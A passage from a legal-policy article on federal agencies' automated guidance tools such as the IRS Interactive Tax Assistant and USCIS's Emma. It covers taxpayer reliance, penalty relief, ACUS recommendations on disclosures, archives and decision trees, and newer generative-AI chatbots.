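Blank and Osofsky's proposals distinguish between unilateral and bilateral guidance. Emma's reply about travel is unilateral, because everyone who asks about that topic sees the same statement. ITA's result on tuition is bilateral, because it depends on facts the user enters. Blank and Osofsky want agencies to let users hold them to unilateral guidance, but not to bilateral guidance, since a bilateral result can be wrong if the user's facts are wrong. People could use either kind as a defense against penalties. The car seller would therefore still owe $6,600 under their proposals.

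Blank and Osofsky justify the binding proposal only for statements that "do not conflict with formal law". This limit avoids a clash with *Richmond*, but it also means users could not hold an agency to an answer that is plainly wrong. The proposal would matter mainly where the law allows more than one reading and the agency later prefers a stricter one. It would be hard to apply to a system that generates its replies, since two people who type the same question may get different text.

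ACUS recommended much less. Under paragraph 18, agencies should let users obtain a dated and time-stamped written record of their exchange with a tool, which could serve as evidence. Under paragraph 19, agencies should consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defense against "a penalty or other consequences for noncompliance", and should announce their position. Under paragraph 20, an agency that believes it can depart from a tool's answer should say so prominently, including in the written record. An agency could comply with all three paragraphs by considering a penalty defense, announcing that it has rejected it, and giving users a dated transcript with a notice that they cannot rely on the tool's answers.

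The ACUS committee's April 2022 draft listed among the tools' downsides a failure to disclose "that users cannot rely on the guidance to bind the agency". The adopted wording at least leaves room for an agency to let users rely on the guidance.

The written record is the most useful of the three measures to the car seller. By the time of an audit, the IRS may have changed ITA's questions, and he would have to prove what he saw. The Tax Adviser similarly advised taxpayers to keep their own copies of FAQs that the IRS does not archive. Blank and Osofsky want the record to contain every question, every answer and the date. They write that ITA offered no downloadable record "until" ACUS adopted its recommendation, which implies that the IRS has since added one.

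Blank and Osofsky also want disclaimers that cover binding effect and penalties separately. A vague disclaimer could weaken the car seller's defense against a penalty. If the IRS simply told ITA users not to rely on the answers, an auditor could argue that his reliance was unreasonable. It would be more helpful to tell him that the IRS may later disagree about the tax but will not charge a penalty if he answered the questions honestly and reasonably followed the result.

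### Objections to protecting users

Some people might enter false facts to get a favorable answer. Blank and Osofsky give the example of a taxpayer who enters an equipment purchase but ignores the requirement that it be for a business. They think this risk is manageable for penalty relief, because the user must show that reliance was reasonable and, for some tax defenses, disclose it to the IRS. A transcript would also help expose lies.

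Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. The car seller answered no to ITA's question about whether the degree was necessary to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. That is partly a legal question, and the IRS could blame his answer for the wrong result. A fair defense would have to protect people who answer such questions reasonably.

Agencies might also respond by hedging their answers or offering fewer of them. Blank and Osofsky see some extra caution as a benefit. But officials told them that the tools could already handle only a limited range of questions, partly for lack of resources, so any cut would leave users with even less help. Shalini Bhargava Ray's *Individualized guidance in the federal bureaucracy* (2024), a report to ACUS, describes some agencies as skeptical of giving individual advice because of its cost and potential unfairness. Penalty relief should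 discourage agencies less than binding answers would, since in the tuition example it costs the IRS $1,320 instead of $7,920. The IRS has extended its promise of relief since 2021, which suggests it finds the cost bearable.

Penalty relief also avoids the objection that agency staff would be overriding statutes. The taxpayer still pays the tax Congress imposed, and Congress wrote the reasonable-cause exception into the tax code.

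### The 2024 recommendation on individualized guidance

ACUS went further in Recommendation 2024-2, adopted in June 2024 and printed in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024). The recommendation covers written advice, such as a private letter ruling, that an agency gives when a person asks about her own circumstances. ACUS advises agencies to develop policies on when people may rely on this advice. Agencies should consider, among other factors, whether the person supplied accurate and complete facts, how formal the agency's procedure was, and whether allowing reliance is necessary to prevent significant hardship. They should also explain in the advice how far people can rely on it.

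Even an agency that does not let people rely on its advice should reduce the hardship for those who followed it, when doing so is appropriate and lawful. ACUS suggests reducing or waiving penalties, or taking enforcement action that applies only to the future. In 2022 it had asked agencies only to consider a penalty defense.

ACUS cites the 2022 recommendation in its 2024 recommendation on individualized guidance but does not say whether the later one covers automated answers. Results from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) resemble individualized guidance, since the user supplies facts and gets a written result. The main difference is that no official reads the facts. This is a good reason for the IRS to stand by a letter ruling but not by an ITA result, but a much weaker reason to penalize someone who answered ITA's questions honestly. ACUS's 2024 advice on waiving penalties would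 therefore suit ITA's users too.

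## What agencies should disclose, and how they should run the tools

A penalty defense helps the car seller only after he has followed a wrong answer. Paragraphs 1–17 of the recommendation are meant to make such answers rarer and easier to notice. They cover what agencies should disclose about the law and the tool, and how to manage the content.

### Warnings about unsettled law

Blank and Osofsky found that some tools had an introductory disclaimer, but none cited the law behind an answer or told users that the law was unsettled. Under paragraph 11, agencies should tell users about the limits of the advice when the law is unclear or its application depends heavily on the facts. Where practicable, they should also let users reach the relevant statutes, rules and decisions through the tool.

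For example, instead of "deductible", ITA's answer about the MBA could read "possibly deductible: the IRS has challenged many MBA deductions, and courts have ruled both ways", with links to the Treasury regulation and a case on each side. The car seller might never read a Tax Court opinion, but he would know to get advice before spending $30,000. A volunteer at a tax clinic could start from the links.

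The IRS has given such warnings in print. Its 2009 guide to individual income tax used a caution symbol to mark a point of unsettled law, and in a 2010 ruling the agency noted that it disagreed with two Tax Court decisions. Blank and Osofsky suggest that a tool could present the reading that favors the government by default, with a warning about contrary authority. That would suit cautious users, but it would also steer people without lawyers toward the stricter reading, which is one of the inequalities they criticize elsewhere in the article.

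Paragraph 11 would have done little to help the permanent resident planning an eight-month trip, because staff can only warn people about problems they have noticed.

### Do people read disclosures?

Officials doubted that extra text would help. One told Blank and Osofsky that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Another said that one administration adds disclosures to government forms and the next removes them. Blank and Osofsky reply that a brief warning and a link are enough, and their sample disclaimer is a single sentence.

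Neither side tested this. The officials' evidence came from users who overlooked part of an answer, which is a reason to keep warnings short but not to leave them out. Under paragraph 7, agencies should use customer research and user testing to design their tools, and the same tests could settle the question. An agency could show an answer with a warning to half the participants and without one to the other half, then ask everyone what they would do next. Users would probably learn to ignore a warning that appeared on every screen, so the IRS would do better to keep it for topics like the MBA.

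Much of the other material ACUS wants agencies to publish is useful even if ordinary users never look at it. Tax preparers, legal aid lawyers and journalists can read it, and if one of them finds an error, the agency can correct the answer for everyone.

### Dates and archives

None of the tools showed users the effective date of an answer, and no agency published an archive of changes, though some kept old material internally. When the IRS changed a question in ITA, it did not announce the change in the tool or on its website, whereas the Treasury explains its changes when it issues final regulations.

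Under paragraph 13, agencies should promptly correct errors and update their tools to reflect new law, give the date of the last update, and keep a searchable public archive that identifies and explains each update. If the IRS audited the car seller two years later, the archive would show which questions ITA contained when he used it, even if he had saved nothing. Outsiders could also see how quickly the IRS had responded to a new statute. The IRS agreed in 2021 to archive some of its FAQs, so archiving is workable at least for ordinary web pages.

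Blank and Osofsky want a date on each statement, which is more useful than ACUS's single date for the tool. A single date for ITA might reflect a correction to the topic on gambling losses, and it would not tell the car seller how old the answer on education is. Even a two-page document can have confusing dates. Federal Student Aid's fact sheet *Meet Aidan* (2023) has March 30, 2023 at the foot of the first page and "Last updated May 21, 2021" at the foot of the second.

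### What a published decision tree reveals

Under paragraph 14, agencies should publish the questions and responses they have programmed into a tool and make them accessible from the tool. Blank and Osofsky ask for the entire decision tree, which is stricter because an agency could publish lists of questions and results without showing which responses lead to which result.

The following tree is an invented, much shortened version of ITA's scholarship topic.

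1. How much of the scholarship was payment for services you had to perform?
   - All: the scholarship is taxable.
   - None: go to question 2.
2. Are you studying for a degree?
   - No: the scholarship is taxable.
   - Yes: go to question 3.
3. Did you spend all of it on tuition and required books?
   - Yes: the scholarship is not taxable.
   - No: the part you spent on other things, such as rent, is taxable.

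The swimmer's parents select "All" and get their result after one question. If they could see the whole tree, they would notice that the result depended on how they understood the word "services". A tax lawyer looking at the tree would notice that it has no question about whether the university would cancel the scholarship after an injury, the fact that mattered in Revenue Ruling 77-263. The parents cannot tell from their session that this question is missing.

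Without the decision tree, an outsider has to run the tool repeatedly with different answers, as the Treasury's auditors did with the collections chatbot. Blank and Osofsky also warn that programmers could reword or reorder questions without the public realizing. Someone might use a published tree to find the answers that produce the result he wants, but he can already do that by retaking the questionnaire.

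Publication would reveal less about Emma. Readers could check every prewritten passage but would not know which questions led to it, because the software matched questions to passages. Paragraph 15 partly fills this gap by recommending that agencies publish how they developed and maintain the learning process of any tool that learns to give different answers over time. In 2023, Federal Student Aid said that Aidan handled more than 3,000 variations of common questions, and it used recorded conversations to identify new skills for Aidan to learn. A useful disclosure would include how often staff had checked the matches and found them wrong.

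### Data use and the notice that a tool is not human

Under paragraph 12, agencies should disclose how they store and use the data they collect through a tool. In May 2024, the IRS told ITA users that their information was anonymous, and that the agency would use it only to answer their question and would discard it when they left a topic. Federal Student Aid tells users in a fact sheet that it records conversations with Aidan and will never share them with third parties, but the fact sheet does not give a retention period. According to The Living Library, USCIS conducted a privacy impact assessment of Emma. That assessment is useful to specialists, but people who type details of their immigration status also need a short privacy notice in the chat window.

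ITA's policy protects privacy, but if the IRS discards what the car seller entered, it cannot later confirm that he answered honestly, so he needs his own copy of his answers.

Paragraph 17 covers notifying users that a tool is not human. This matters most for Emma, which had a picture of a brown-haired woman and opened with "Hi, I'm Emma". A government post, *Emma* (2016), described Emma as "not a live agent", and the USCIS website called it a computer-generated assistant. Blank and Osofsky want the notice in the conversation itself, since people can open the chat without reading either page. USCIS now lets staff take over some chats, so it would make sense to tell users when that happens.

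### Who decides what a tool tells people

Blank and Osofsky found that agencies produced content for the tools in two ways. In some agencies, a small team under a "product owner" drew on text that the agency had already cleared for its website and other channels. In others, a larger team wrote new text for the tool and watched for changes in the law, and agency lawyers approved each revision. The first method keeps the tool consistent with the website but repeats any omissions in the source text.

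The authors write that employees at several agencies did not know the internal process. Some people involved in programming did not know who made the final decisions about legal content or who reviewed new legislation and court rulings. In the article, the authors give a milder account. They write that they themselves were not always sure who monitored the law, and that officials generally understood content specialists to be responsible. Ten interviews were too few to establish how common the confusion was.

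One official said that staff found it easier to update a tool when the law had actively changed than when guidance had gradually become outdated. A run of court decisions on MBA deductions could easily make guidance outdated little by little.

In a later essay, Blank and Osofsky report that agency lawyers were often unsure how the systems developed their guidance and were not always involved in assessing it. Procedurally Taxing's *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021) describes a related concern from their earlier work, that coders were making decisions about guidance that the IRS's legal officials might not fully understand. By contrast, groups within the IRS extensively review and document changes to its printed publications. At that stage, Blank and Osofsky thought some form of central review and public comment was a promising reform.

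ACUS chose a lighter approach. Under paragraph 5, agencies should adopt and publish clear procedures for designing, maintaining and reviewing content. For ITA's education topic, a useful procedure would name the office that owns the text, the lawyer who approves it and the person who reads new Tax Court decisions. The procedures should include testing by internal and external researchers "to ensure accessibility and effectiveness". That phrase omits legal accuracy, though paragraph 3 lists it among the general aims. Blank and Osofsky would have outside practitioners check that answers are consistent with the law. A usability test would probably not catch an omission like the one in Emma's reply about the eight-month trip.

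Most of the agencies with these tools had bought at least part of the technology from outside vendors. This got the tools running quickly, but vendors that mainly serve businesses may not build in disclaimers about the law. Under paragraph 6, GSA should regularly evaluate the costs and benefits of using vendors and share the results with agencies. Blank and Osofsky also propose that the government consider developing its own templates, but ACUS left that proposal out. A template with source links, dates and a transcript button would make it easier for agencies to follow several of the other paragraphs.

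### Users and other sources of help

Under paragraphs 8 and 9, agencies should write in plain language and review whether a tool meets the needs of its intended users. In their 2023 list, Blank and Osofsky also want agencies to study users' race, income, education, marital status, gender and disability, for example through a survey at the end of a session. ACUS did not recommend collecting any of this. Without some of this data, an agency will find it hard to tell whether a tool serves poorer users as well as it serves richer ones. The IRS would have to keep the survey optional and separate, since it promises ITA users anonymity. In support, Blank and Osofsky cited a 2021 executive order on equity data, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

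Blank and Osofsky want automated tools to offer a human contact when the tool cannot answer a question. Paragraph 10 of ACUS's recommendation is slightly broader because it also covers users who are having difficulty with the tool. When Blank and Osofsky studied ITA, its answer screen had no help line, and Emma's users had to leave the chat and search the USCIS website for one. Nepyork reported that USCIS has since promoted its live chat with staff.

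Paragraph 16 recommends that agencies let users offer feedback or report errors, but it does not recommend that anyone read what they send. The IRS, for example, invited feedback through its collections chatbot but neither collected nor reviewed it. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that the comments they did receive were often about technical matters, such as the interface. To learn about legal errors, an agency will probably have to ask advisers who know the law.

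Under paragraph 4, automated tools should not displace an agency's other ways of giving people access to the law. The authors say these should include better-trained phone staff, free legal clinics and free tax filing, and they want lawmakers to consider drafting clearer rules. The Trump administration's proposal to replace many agency workers with chatbots is hard to reconcile with paragraph 4.

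### When a model writes each answer

ACUS adopted its recommendation five months before the release of ChatGPT, and some tools have changed since. Alongside the 2026–27 federal student aid form, the U.S. Department of Education announced that it had upgraded its Aidan chatbot with generative AI. AcademicJobs' *Concerns Rise Over AI Use in Federal Student Aid Administration* describes the new version as handling questions about applications, loan balances and repayment. The Department of Veterans Affairs also launched an AI helpdesk in August 2026, according to Will's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* (2026). FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) covers a tool that looks up public statistics, so it probably doesn't provide legal guidance.

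Most of the Recommendation's paragraphs apply easily to a generative tool. Its users still need warnings about unsettled law, a data notice, a way to report errors and a way to reach a person. Paragraphs 14 and 15 are harder to apply. Paragraph 14 covers "programmed responses", but a tool that composes its replies has no finite list of them. Paragraph 15 covers tools that learn to give different answers over time. An agency could argue that neither paragraph applies to a model that has stopped learning but still words each reply differently.

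Agencies could publish other material to serve the same purpose.

| Material | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Links to official sources beside each reply | Whether the source supports the reply | Few users will follow the links |
| Dated record of the model, its instructions and its source documents | What the agency changed, and when | It does not show what any user read |
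| Test questions and scored replies for each version | How often the tool makes known errors | It misses questions nobody thought to test |
| Sample of real conversations, without personal details | Errors that the tests missed | Removing every identifying detail is difficult |

Test results are the closest substitute for the published decision tree. For example, USCIS could ask a generative system the eight-month question in fifty different wordings, have immigration lawyers check whether each reply mentioned the effect on citizenship, and publish the score whenever it changed the model. This dated record would only partly replace the archive under paragraph 13, because rerunning an old question on an old version may not reproduce the original reply. A user's own transcript therefore becomes more important.

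### Wallace on government "slop"

Clint Wallace, a tax law professor at the University of South Carolina, doubts that agencies will improve their guidance without firmer controls. In *Democratizing to Protect Against Government "Slop"*, his contribution to the 2025 symposium, he writes that Congress has kept adding complicated rules for ordinary people, and that the amount of the child tax credit has changed almost every year since 2019. Meanwhile, the IRS has lost the money and staff it needs to explain those rules. Wallace expects the agency to fill the gap with more automated or generated answers.

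Administrative law offers little protection against bad chatbot replies. Agencies do not put the replies through public comment, and a person misled by one may be unable to challenge it in court, because it may not count as a final agency action. Wallace predicts "unconstrained government 'slop'" as a result. In *The Future of Agency Communications*, a chapter of their book, Blank and Osofsky (2025) connect automated guidance to a wider democratic deficit in administrative law.

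Wallace considers transparency the strongest part of Blank and Osofsky's proposals, but he would prefer to give generative AI to human staff. IRS employees already work from the Internal Revenue Manual, a public set of instructions that tax advisers also read to predict how the agency will treat a client. An employee with a good AI tool could find the relevant passage without putting the caller on hold for five to seven minutes, and could also ask about the swimmer's scholarship terms.

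Staffing is the obstacle to Wallace's proposal, which he admits may be wishful thinking. According to a 2023 report he cites from the Treasury's tax inspector general, training one revenue agent for small-business cases takes two to three years. Training every 100 recruits occupies 18 experienced agents full time for two years. Phone staff need less training, but few callers could reach them even in 2021. Staff could also repeat an AI tool's mistakes to callers.

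Even if the IRS never hires the staff, it could reasonably publish the instructions and source documents it gives a chatbot, since it publishes the manual of instructions it gives its employees.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

ITA's downloadable record is still the best evidence that the recommendation changed a tool. Some practices that appear to comply with the disclosure paragraphs predate the recommendation. The Federal Student Aid fact sheet's page on recorded conversations dates from 2021, and the post describing Emma as "not a live agent" dates from 2016.

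In May 2024, ITA's opening page had a clear data notice and a list of topics, but no archive or full set of questions and responses. In August 2026, the IRS still invited people on its website to use ITA to "find reliable answers". That description is bold, because ITA gave unqualified answers on unsettled law when Blank and Osofsky studied it.

ACUS has since addressed related subjects. In Recommendation 2023-1, ACUS (2023) urged Congress to set statutory standards for the legal materials that agencies must publish. If Congress passed such a law and it covered chatbot content, agencies could no longer treat paragraph 14 as optional. ACUS also adopted a recommendation in 2023 on using algorithms to review old regulations and one in 2024 on using them to enforce regulations. A recommendation from its June 2026 plenary, printed in ACUS (2026), deals with how agencies consult each other when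 they write rules.

ACUS can only make recommendations, but the White House budget office can set requirements for agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets rules for how they use AI. According to AcademicJobs, the memo requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers and, for high-impact uses such as deciding who gets student aid, to assess the risks and ensure human oversight. It also emphasizes public inventories of AI uses and a process for appeals.

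These rules only partly overlap with ACUS's advice. The high-impact requirements apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. An agency could argue that a chatbot explaining the law doesn't make decisions, even if a user gives up a benefit because of what she read. ITA may not count as AI, because it follows rules that IRS staff wrote. The public would learn from an inventory entry that a chatbot exists, but a lawyer looking for the missing question about the swimmer's scholarship would still need the decision tree.
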